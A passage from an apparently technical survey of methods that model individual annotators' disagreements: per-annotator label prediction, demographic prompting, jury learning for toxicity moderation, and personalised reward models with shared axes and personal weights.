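The model predicts opposite labels for the same text. The directions explain the difference, since both annotators object to mockery but only Quentin excuses it when it is playful. For an equally mocking comment with no playfulness, h = (2, 0), both scores would be 2.

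Two annotators can get opposite labels even when the model uses the same direction for both. One such model adds a personal term to a shared score, giving w·h + v·e_j. With w = (1, −0.5) and v = (0, 1), the friendly comment scores 1.5 for Petra and −0.5 for Quentin, so their labels again differ. But Petra's score is 2 higher than Quentin's on every text, so the personal term captures that she is stricter without capturing what she objects to. In a preference pair, this term is the same for both responses and cancels, so this kind of strictness cannot affect the choice between them.

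The network of Deng and colleagues lies between these cases. It passes the annotator's vector through many nonlinear layers together with the text, so the vector's effect may change from text to text, and there may be no fixed direction for each annotator. To look for one, a researcher could freeze one set of hidden states for all annotators, fit a linear probe to each person's labels, and test the probes on new texts. The heads of Davani and colleagues don't require this step, because for a yes-or-no label, the difference between the two rows of W_j is already a direction in the space of text representations. Reward models with shared axes and personal weights also multiply a representation of the text by a person's weights.

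Plots of annotator vectors also need careful interpretation, because the individual coordinates of e_j have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting M to compensate changes the coordinates but leaves every prediction and each direction M e_j unchanged.

### Grouping annotators by behaviour

A developer can look for groups of annotators who label alike instead of modelling everyone separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by their agreement and trains a model for each cluster. This performed better than both majority voting and a separate model for each annotator, and it used fewer resources than the separate models.

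In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) train a network to predict each annotator's label from the text and the annotator's ID, without any demographic data. They then compress the network's final hidden states to fewer dimensions and sort them into clusters, which they call voices. They look up the political leaning and education of the people in each cluster only after the clusters are formed.

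The best version produced 19 clusters of annotators from 784 people's judgments of whether news sentences were biased. The political make-up of 37% of the clusters differed from the whole dataset's by more than 10 percentage points, and the educational make-up of 21% differed by that much. One cluster was 64% left-leaning, compared with 44% of all annotators. In a second dataset, on global warming, one cluster was unusually well educated and 66% Republican, compared with 21% Republican overall.

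Each point in these clusters represents a text paired with an annotator, so one annotator can appear in several clusters. A voice is therefore a pattern of reactions to certain texts rather than a fixed set of people. The evidence that these patterns are real is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the number of clusters to maximise their separation, and a small cluster can differ from the whole by 10 points by chance. They also warn that the network may have used annotators' IDs as a shortcut, which would make points cluster by annotator instead of by opinion.

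### Past labels in the prompt

A large language model can predict an annotator's labels without a stored vector for each person. The prompt contains some texts with the labels that the annotator gave them, followed by a new text, and the model predicts the annotator's label for the new text. Two teams used this method in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition and took the top two places. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which had one task for predicting individual labels and another for predicting their distribution.

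Sorensen and Choi won both tasks with the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025). They trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on prompts of this kind, first from more than 40 other datasets and then from each competition dataset. The runners-up, who described their system in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), focused on choosing which past labels to show. Both teams predicted individual annotators' labels, then combined the predictions into a distribution.

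The table gives the error in predicting each annotator's labels. For the irony and inference datasets, this is the share of labels predicted incorrectly. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Always the most frequent label | Winning system | Without demographics | With one past label instead of many | Best other team |
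|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 | 0.124 |

Prediction worked well on the two datasets where four people had each labelled hundreds of items and explained their answers. A BERT-based system did best on both, though each test set had only 50 items. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators and covered nine languages, only the winning system did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label, and the difference was less than three points. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well systems predict new annotators' labels.

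### Whether demographics help

Demographic data is easier to collect than a long record of someone's labels, but even a real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' labels. If 55% of women and 45% of men would call a comment toxic, a guess based on gender alone is right 55% of the time. Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy.

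Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help predict toxicity labels, using data from 5,002 people who gave about 22 labels each. They added a layer for each demographic group, such as an age band or a gender, to a model with one head per annotator. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. The demographic layers did not significantly improve on either the original model or the random groups. For women, for example, the F1 score was 62.3% with demographic layers, 62.2% without them and 62.4% with random groups.

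This result concerns what demographics add when a model already has some of a person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can still be a starting point when the model has none. They also note that jury learning, which predicts the votes of a chosen panel, benefited from group information on the same data, but only compared with a model of aggregated labels.

Later evidence also indicates that a person's own labels are more informative than their demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education and found no significant gain, whereas training on individuals' own annotations helped by a relatively large margin. In the competition, removing demographics from Sorensen and Choi's system had almost no effect on its performance, but removing past labels reduced it much more. Another team did report gains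 from nationality and ethnicity with a smaller model, RoBERTa. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, which suggests that surveys often record the wrong attributes.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, how a person would rate a text, given only that person's demographic attributes. They tried every combination of attributes on five tasks. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with demographics. Mistral's agreement with annotators, measured by kappa, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four models did best without demographics, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

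The paper concludes that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and that the full set never helps. The comparison favours small sets, though, because it uses the best result for each size. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so the smaller sizes have many more chances of a lucky score. The pattern also has exceptions. On emotions, Llama gained only from certain sets of four or five attributes.

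Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that an attribute's influence on human labels did not predict whether mentioning it in a prompt would help a model. None of 25 correlations was significant, though some used only five attributes. The researchers suggest that an attribute helps when its groups react to words in similar ways. On sentiment, words that shifted women's labels in one direction tended to shift men's in the other (rank correlation −0.63). Such opposed reactions need not make prompting fail, since a prompt can name one gender at a time, but they would be a reason to look for a contested axis.

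### Criticisms and replies

Most annotators give too few labels to train a separate model for each of them. Perspectivists argue that annotators can share most of a model. Xu and Jurgens report good results from partial pooling, which assumes that annotators' parameters come from a common distribution and so keeps the estimates for annotators with few labels close to the average. Sharing works less well for unusual annotators, because the average is a poor guide to how they label.

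In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets to find which annotators' labels are predicted less accurately. They related the prediction error for each annotator to how often others gave the same text a different label and to how few texts the annotator had labelled. The squared error, as a fraction of the squared range of the rating scale, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.4 squared points. Labelling fewer texts had no significant effect (an increase of 0.001, p = 0.158).

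Additional labels from a person may still help. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different people rather than removing labels from the same person. When Sorensen and Choi cut each person's past labels in the prompt to one, the error rose on all four datasets. The result for disagreement is also ambiguous, because a person with unpopular values and a person who clicks at random both disagree with others, but only the first person's labels are predictable in principle.

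That ambiguity leads to another criticism, that perspectivism treats mistakes as points of view. Deng and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart, and rely on the checks that each dataset's creators made. Prediction partly answers the criticism, because random slips are unpredictable. If knowing the annotator improves predictions on new texts, something about that person's labelling must be stable, though it could be a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions.

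For VariErr, the source of the competition's inference data, four people labelled 500 items and explained their labels, then judged whether each explanation was valid. An annotator who rejected their own explanation had probably made a mistake, while one who stood by it when the other three rejected it had read the item differently. The competition used only data from the first round, before these judgments were made.

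Critics also ask how to score a model when there is no single truth. Davani et al. and Muscato et al. still scored some of their main results against the majority label, which rewards agreement with the aggregate that perspectivism questions. The competition instead compared predictions with individual labels and with the whole distribution of labels. For irony, the distance between two distributions was the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the annotators split 60/40 and the model predicts 100/0, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

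These measures avoid the majority label but are still affected by noise in human answers. If a population splits 60/40 and five random members label the text, a model that predicts 60/40 exactly will still be 0.33 away from their labels on average. The winning system's distance on irony, where about five people labelled each text, was 0.422. Noise also limits how accurately a model can predict individual labels. If people contradict themselves in a quarter of cases, as in the experiment on four language tasks, and are all equally inconsistent, even a perfect model of their leanings will get about 15% of yes-or-no labels wrong. The winner's error rate on irony was 28.9%, which leaves room for improvement, but the amount can't be estimated without repeated labels from the same people.

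## Jury learning: choosing whose predicted judgments decide

A forum must either remove a comment or leave it up, even when annotators disagree about whether it is toxic. Even if a model predicts each annotator's label, somebody still has to decide how to combine the predictions. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that the developer state whose predicted labels count, and in what proportion, as if filling the seats of a jury.

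### From ratings to a verdict

They tested the idea on a large set of toxicity ratings from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 17,280 crowdworkers in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, from 0 for "not at all toxic" to 4 for "extremely toxic". If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. Disagreement over ordinary comments is probably lower, because Kumar and colleagues included more comments of the kinds that had divided people in a pilot study.

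Gordon and colleagues predict each annotator's rating from three inputs: a vector for the comment from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets; a learned vector for the annotator; and learned vectors for the annotator's groups. The groups cover gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and the importance of religion. The network multiplies these inputs in several layers. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will rate a film. Most annotators rated only 20 comments, but the group vectors let the model also use ratings from similar people.

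The developer then describes who should sit in each of twelve seats. One seat might call for a Black juror and another for a conservative woman. To rule on a comment, the system draws a random annotator who fits each description, predicts the twelve ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages:

verdict(x) = median over t = 1, …, 100 of (1/12) Σₛ r̂(x, jₜₛ)

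Here jₜₛ is the annotator in seat s of jury t, and r̂ is that annotator's predicted rating of comment x. A verdict of 1 or more means toxic. This median of means changes little if the model is badly wrong about a few annotators, but it does not protect against an error that affects most of a group. The system also reports how many of the 100 juries would have ruled the other way.

Suppose someone comments "Nice work, genius" under a photo of a crooked shelf. The model predicts that half of the parents in the dataset would rate the comment 2 and the other half would rate it 1. It predicts that half of the people without children would rate it 1 and the other half would rate it 0. A hobby forum gives parents three of the twelve jury seats, and a website for families gives them eight.

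| Composition | Verdict score | Verdict | Share of juries that would call it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parents, 9 others | (3 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.75 | Not toxic | 7% |
| 8 parents, 4 others | (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 12 = 1.17 | Toxic | 93% |

Every annotator's predicted rating is the same in both rows. Gordon and colleagues also compute the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. On the hobby forum, giving parents three more seats would raise the score to 1 and change the verdict to toxic.

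Over 100 draws, the verdict settles near the average of the group means, weighted by seats. Differences within a group affect how often individual juries dissent, but they have little effect on the verdict. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, do without individual jurors and set the weights directly. Their model predicts how each annotator group a would label a comment about group t, and chooses the label y with the highest value of

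Σₐ π(a, t) p(y | x, a, t)

where the weights π(a, t) sum to 1 across annotator groups. In their experiments, the group that a comment targets gets all the weight, so predictions for Black annotators alone decide about comments that target Black people. The weights come in only after training, so a developer can change them without retraining the model.

### How well the model predicts its jurors

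On 5,000 comments it had not seen, Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points. The average error was 0.90 for a BERTweet classifier trained on aggregated ratings, which makes one prediction per comment for all annotators. That classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12. Gordon and colleagues' model reduced this to 0.65, close to its error of 0.62 for Asian annotators.

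A jury averages its members' predicted ratings, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the predicted average missed the actual one by 0.27. If the ten individual errors of 0.61 were independent, the average would miss by roughly 0.61/√10 = 0.19, so the errors on a given comment are partly in the same direction. Shared errors matter most for small groups. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model which borrows too much information from similar people can erase unusual perspectives. If it pulls a small group's predicted ratings towards everyone else's, giving that group more seats will change fewer verdicts than seating the real people would.

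In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) retrained the jury model on five datasets to compare it with their own. It was often second-best at predicting individual ratings but did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, where only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test sets. When they averaged each text's ratings before comparing the models, the two performed similarly on the same data. A model can apparently predict the average rating fairly well while mispredicting individual ratings, and a developer who changes the jury's composition relies on the individual predictions. This weakness is less serious for juries drawn from the training annotators, as Gordon and colleagues' are, than for a jury meant to represent a forum's own users.

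### What a demographic seat represents

Filling a jury seat by race or gender risks the ecological fallacy, because it implies that any member can speak for the group. Gordon and colleagues respond that their system draws different members for each jury and shows where each one falls within the group's range of opinion. Their results also show that group membership reveals little about a person. Without the annotator vectors, the model's average error was 0.81, so group information alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61.

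Even that share may be too high. *Beyond Demographics* found that demographic attributes helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so that the attributes identified the individual. For new annotators, the attributes barely improved on predictions from the text alone. Xu and colleagues count 2,523 combinations of six attributes among the 17,172 annotators in the toxicity data, or about seven people per combination. Gordon and colleagues used seven attributes.

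Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a more favourable conclusion about demographics from the same toxicity data. Using eight attributes together, they predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model that had a separate head for each annotator and no demographics. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from demographics because the earlier model also needed a head for each annotator, and each head had too few labels to learn from. But about two-thirds of Zhang and Çöltekin's test annotators also appear in their training data, so the name-tag explanation remains open. Their text-only model learned from majority labels, so its low score of 0.486 partly reflects the loss of individual labels.

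Assigning jury seats by demographic group can change a verdict even when group membership predicts individual judgments poorly, as long as the groups differ on average. Kumar and colleagues found that identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of rating a comment toxic by 1.64, with other factors held constant. If half of other people would call a comment toxic, about 62% of LGBTQ+ people would. Filling all twelve seats with LGBTQ+ jurors would then add about one and a half votes for toxic, enough to decide a close case. Gupta and colleagues tested how much worse predictions become when each group is treated as uniform. Training on every label gave an F1 of 0.64 over all predictions, compared with 0.61 for training on one combined label per group. The difference was smaller when they averaged the scores across groups, at 0.65 compared with 0.64.

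### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 content moderators from Discord and Reddit to see what jury compositions people would choose. Each moderator saw a sample of comments from a hypothetical platform and allotted twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two whose moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

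The moderators' juries differed from the one implicit in the dataset, which was 74% White. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the dataset, or about nine seats in twelve instead of three. They gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

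On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the aggregated classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions involved more divisive comments, on which two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. However, the 13.6% reflects both the new jury composition and the new model. The jury model predicts ratings more accurately than the classifier, so it would presumably have reversed some decisions even with the default composition, which was 74% White. Running it with that composition would separate the two effects.

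The method gives considerable power to whoever chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. An operator could also use their search for the smallest jury change that reverses a verdict to find which seats to reassign to get the answer they want. The researchers recommend that organisations publish their jury compositions and let outsiders try alternatives. They compare the resulting disputes to the challenges that lawyers in US courts can bring against the improper removal of a juror.

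Pooling the labels also sets the jury's composition. Kumar and colleagues accepted US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had an approval rating of at least 95% and would take a survey for one dollar. The jury was 74% White because of those rules and who happened to respond. The aggregated classifier didn't display that figure, so nobody had to defend it.

### Juries that choose a response

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies jury learning to an assistant's answers, using personal reward models as jurors. First, the developer uses preference pairs from many annotators to learn a reward basis and each annotator's weights on it. Second, when a request arrives, a language model writes varied candidate responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. Third, as people's values change, the developer recruits new annotators and adds their reward models to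 the jury pool.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting for the second stage because language models tend to write several versions of the same answer. In the bakery example, suppose seven of twelve jurors favour blunt advice and five favour hedged advice. The candidates include two nearly identical blunt responses, which get four and three first choices, and one hedged response, which gets five. If only first choices counted, the hedged response would win, although most jurors wanted a blunt one. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choice. The weaker blunt response drops out and its three votes go to the other blunt response, which wins seven to five.

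A ranking leaves out how strongly a juror prefers one response to another, so multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten would not change it. Using rankings avoids having to compare one person's reward units with another's, but it gives a minority with strong preferences no more influence than one with weak preferences.

For the third stage, new annotators answer some of the original comparison questions, and the developer keeps the basis fixed. If v lists the rewards that the basis functions give to a response, a new annotator's weights w minimise

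−Σ log σ(w·(v_preferred − v_rejected)) + λ‖w‖²

The sum covers that person's choices. The second term keeps the weights finite when some set of weights fits a few choices perfectly. With a basis of six functions, the developer estimates only six numbers for each newcomer.

Freedman tested the process on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis was six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set each century's weights by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century annotators, for example, were traditionalists, with an average weight of −1.0 on equality and +1.2 on both authority and purity. Reward models fitted to 20 choices from each annotator ranked 86–91% of new response pairs in the same order as the true reward models. The test was favourable because Freedman simulated the choices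 with the same Bradley–Terry model and basis used to fit them, and real annotators may depart from both.

Juries from the three centuries chose three different answers on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. As Freedman acknowledges, such results depend largely on the chosen weights, so they are not evidence of what people in those centuries would have said.

The juries with ten members from each century are more informative because they show how much the outcome depends on the voting rule. In 67% of 200 random draws, instant-runoff voting elected an answer that denied women political rights. Copeland's method, which favours the response that wins the most head-to-head contests, and the Borda count, which awards points by rank, most often elected an answer that would extend the vote to women gradually. Instant-runoff voting probably eliminated this compromise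 early because few jurors ranked it first. So although instant-runoff voting protects against near-duplicates, it can reject answers that many people would accept. On whether the state should try people accused of witchcraft, the mixed jury most often elected a "yes" under all four rules that Freedman tried, so changing the rule did not offset the effect of giving the 16th century a third of the seats.

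To keep a jury current, Freedman proposes retaining only the jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round, old jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's, or 2δ with five rounds. A shorter window lowers this bound but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury represents the population less reliably. Errors in the fitted weights also add to the distance.

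The bound does not cover anything the fixed basis cannot express. Freedman defines each person's true values as the closest match the basis allows. A future annotator with a concern that none of the basis functions captures would therefore count as perfectly represented once the fit found that match. The shared basis also weakens Freedman's suggestion that an assistant would find a varied jury harder to exploit than a single reward model. If one basis function wrongly rewards flattery, for example, the flaw affects every juror who gives that function weight.

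## Reward models with shared axes and personal weights

Freedman chose the jurors' shared axes by hand, using six moral concerns from a questionnaire. But many disputes between annotators are about verbosity or format, which no moral questionnaire covers, and nobody has a complete list of the other things they disagree about. Several methods therefore learn both the shared axes and each annotator's weights from the annotators' choices.

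### From one direction per person to a few shared ones

Write e(x, y) for the frozen hidden state of response y to prompt x. With enough data, a developer could fit a separate reward model for each person u, with its own direction d_u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ d_u

The right-hand side is the dot product of the two vectors. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use hidden states with 4,096 entries, so each person's direction would contain 4,096 unknown numbers. The median annotator in Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons. Low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, gets around the shortage by assuming that everyone's direction mixes the same K directions in different amounts:

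d_u = w_u1 v₁ + … + w_uK v_K = V w_u

The columns of V are the shared directions, and w_u lists person u's weights. Substituting this into the first formula gives the central model:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The name "low-rank" refers to the table of everyone's directions, which has rank at most K. For 1,000 people and K = 6, the number of unknowns falls from about 4.1 million to about 31,000.

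We can read the product in two ways. Multiplying e by V first gives K scores for the response, such as its bluntness and length, which w_u then weights. Multiplying V by w_u first gives person u's direction in the space of hidden states.

### Fitting the axes and the weights together

For each recorded choice, let δ be the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the choice a probability of σ(δᵀ V w_u), and training minimises

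−Σ log σ(δᵀ V w_u)

over V and all the weights at once. The sum covers every choice by every person. (Bose and colleagues average within each person first, so that prolific annotators don't dominate.) If the model currently gives the recorded choice a probability p, gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to

Δw_u ∝ (1 − p) Vᵀδ, ΔV ∝ (1 − p) δ w_uᵀ

A choice that the model already expected therefore changes little. Under the second formula, annotators who disagree can still push a shared direction the same way. Suppose there is one shared direction, with a weight of +1 for one annotator and −1 for another, and they choose opposite responses from the same pair. Their δ vectors have opposite signs, but so do their weights, so both choices push the shared direction the same way. In pooled training, the two choices would push it opposite ways and largely cancel.

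Fitting V with the weights fixed, or the weights with V fixed, is an ordinary logistic regression. Fitting both is harder because different starting values can lead to different solutions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) get starting values from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They apply singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. Without this step, their results varied much more from run to run. The table requires many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do, so the researchers had a language model play the participants and supply 50 judgments per prompt. LoRe does not need this overlap because V acts on hidden states, so choices about different pairs still inform the same columns of V.

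### Three annotators and two axes

Suppose hidden states have only three entries, and V has the columns (1, 0, 1) for bluntness and (0, 1, 1) for length. Suppose also that a third bakery response, D, is as blunt as A but gives a long list of reasons.

| Response | Hidden state | Bluntness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt and short | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B, hedged and medium | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
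| D, blunt and long | (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 |

Ines likes blunt, short answers. Jonas likes hedged, short ones. Karim likes long answers and doesn't mind how blunt they are.

| Annotator | Weights (bluntness, length) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of D | Picks A over B | Picks D over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 92% | 82% |
| Jonas | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 18% | 8% |
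| Karim | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 73% |

For example, Ines's reward for A is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Her direction V w is (1, −0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with A's hidden state is also 1.5.

Jonas and Karim both tend to pick B over A, but for different reasons, which become apparent when D replaces A. The three weight vectors average to zero, so the average reward is zero for every response. In pooled data, A beats B 46% of the time and D beats B 54% of the time, so a reward model trained on that data would learn almost nothing, even though all three people have clear preferences.

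### Adding a person

With V fixed, the developer estimates a newcomer's K weights by the same penalised regression that Freedman uses to add jurors. Suppose Lena picks B over A and then D over B. She picks the longer response both times, but her pick is less blunt than the alternative in the first choice and blunter in the second. With a penalty of ½‖w‖², the best-fitting weights are 0 on bluntness and 0.67 on length. These two choices place Lena near Karim, but a mistake in either would have changed her weights.

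Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which questions to ask a newcomer. They generate a pair of responses that differ along the combination of axes that remains most uncertain after the newcomer's earlier choices. After Lena's first choice, asking about D and B scores higher on their measure than asking about D and A or repeating the first question. In their test, 15 selected questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

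The assistant itself doesn't need retraining for each new person, because existing methods can guide its responses towards any weighted mix of the K rewards while it runs.

### Signed weights and weights that sum to one

Bose and colleagues restrict each person's weights to a simplex, meaning that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With K = 1, the only weight allowed is 1, so everyone has the same reward and LoRe reduces to the pooled model. In the original bakery split, LoRe could do no better than the pooled difference of 0.31. Shenfeld and colleagues allow weights of either sign, so a single bluntness direction with weights of +2 and −2 represents both groups exactly.

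LoRe can represent the same split with K = 2 if one column rewards bluntness and the other rewards its opposite. Its weights make each person's direction a weighted average of the columns. With two columns, every direction lies on the line segment between them, and with three, in the triangle they form. The directions for Ines, Jonas and Karim do not lie on one line, so LoRe needs three columns for them, while a signed model needs two. Comparing K between the two kinds of model is therefore misleading.

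The restriction helps when a newcomer has made only a few choices, because it keeps the fitted weights from becoming extreme. But anyone whose tastes lie outside the triangle gets a reward on its edge. The restricted model may also be unable to represent a newcomer who shares Ines's tastes but holds them twice as strongly, whereas a signed model can double the weights.

### What the data can and cannot determine

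It is tempting to name the columns of V and treat them as the axes on which people disagree. But the data do not determine the columns, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, any more than they determine the coordinates of annotator vectors. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V by VR and replace each w_u by R⁻¹w_u. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u

and every reward and every predicted choice stays the same.

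If we keep the bluntness column in the example but replace the length column with the sum of the two, Ines's weights become (1.5, −0.5), Jonas's (−0.5, −0.5) and Karim's (−1, 1). Both versions make identical predictions, and the first column still measures bluntness, yet Karim is indifferent to it in the original version and apparently dislikes it in the new one. A single weight is therefore meaningless without the rest of the basis, and so is a cluster of annotators with similar weights.

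The change preserves each person's direction V w_u, the space that the columns of V span, the population direction (the average of everyone's directions), and the difference between any two people's directions. Recovering all of these requires training data in which the paired responses differ along every relevant direction and the annotators' weights together span all K dimensions.

Extra constraints narrow the choice of R but don't determine it. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, but rotating the weights doesn't change their total size. LoRe's constraint doesn't fix the corners of the triangle, because any larger triangle around the same people fits equally well. Researchers can choose a basis by convention, such as principal components, which order the axes by how much variation each explains. Shenfeld and colleagues present their axes this way, with labels that GPT-4 wrote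 after comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" closely resemble the traits that the researchers had given their simulated users, but for real annotators there is no such list to check the labels against.

### Ideal points and latent variables

PAL, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that each person has an ideal point z_u and that the reward of a response falls with its squared distance from that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. PAL can therefore represent someone who prefers medium-length answers, whereas a reward that is linear in length always favours either the longest or the shortest.

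The two models are closer than they look. If PAL measures distance directly between hidden states, the reward difference between A and B is

2z_uᵀ(e_A − e_B) − (‖e_A‖² − ‖e_B‖²)

The first term gives each person a direction, as in LoRe, and the second is the same for everybody. In practice PAL first passes the vectors through a small neural network, so the directions lie in that network's output space. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of LoRe's formula.

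Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), also in 2024. An encoder network maps a person's past choices to a vector z_u, and a second network computes the reward from z_u and the hidden state. A new person needs no fitting, because the encoder computes their z_u in one pass. As in the network of Deng and colleagues, the reward need not be linear, so a person may have no fixed direction.

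### How well the methods predict new people

Bose and colleagues compared all three methods with a pooled model on the same frozen hidden states. The table shows the percentage of new people's choices that each method predicted correctly, given a few choices from each person.

| Test | New people | Choices from each | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
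| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

These accuracies are as first published, before a later correction. The PersonalLLM test suits LoRe unusually well because LoRe assumes exactly the kind of reward that the test simulates. Each simulated person's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that sum to one. LoRe's advantage was smaller on Reddit, where it was 6.2 points ahead of the pooled model with 100 training choices from each of the original annotators. With 150, its lead shrank to 2.4 points because the pooled model improved.

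On PRISM, LoRe scored 71.0% both for people in the training data and for new people, while PAL fell from 70.8% to 59.0%. LoRe's result would be remarkable if it held, since four choices carry little information about a person.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran their own comparison on simulated users, each of whom preferred replies with two traits, such as being concise or informal. After ten answers from a new user, their method, reward factorization, scored 83%, VPL 80% and PAL 59%. The paper describes the measure as a classification score in one place and a win rate in another. After 20 answers, reward factorization rose to 85%, while VPL stayed at 80%. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well as reward factorization. In both comparisons, the team that proposed the winning method also ran the rival methods, so neither shows how PAL and VPL would perform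 if their designers ran them.

In the same study, 28 volunteers each chose between responses to 30 prompts. The researchers used 15 of each person's choices to fit the weights, on axes learned entirely from simulated users. For the other 15 prompts, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57–77%. This is good evidence that volunteers liked the adapted responses better, but weaker evidence for personal directions, because the comparison was with GPT-4o's default response rather than one adapted to somebody else. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers, making the same adjustment for everybody would also have won.

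### How many people, and how many choices from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also represent people as linear combinations of shared features. They illustrate the value of knowing the person with a game in which a player picks a response before learning who will judge it. In the bakery split, a player who always picks A satisfies the judge 57.6% of the time, while one who knows the judge's leaning in advance does so 88.1% of the time.

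Their main result is a bound on how far a model's error on its training choices can differ from its error across the whole population. For a fixed model and a large number m of annotators who each make n choices, the bound is roughly

√(2g (W/n + B) / m)

W measures how much the error varies among one person's choices, B measures how much the average error varies between people, and g depends only on the desired level of confidence. Collecting more choices from the same people shrinks W/n but doesn't change B, so some error remains no matter how many choices each person makes. For a fixed total of mn choices, the bound is smallest when every choice comes from a different person.

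Following that advice literally would defeat personalisation, because one choice barely constrains a person's K weights. It makes more sense for learning V, where a broad range of annotators matters. The people whose weights the developer needs would still need longer sessions. Barreto and colleagues also prove that if everyone agrees, the extra flexibility of distinguishing between people brings no benefit and may increase the data needed. In their experiments, the personalised model's advantage over a pooled one grew with the number of annotators and how much they disagreed.

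### Weights that depend on the prompt

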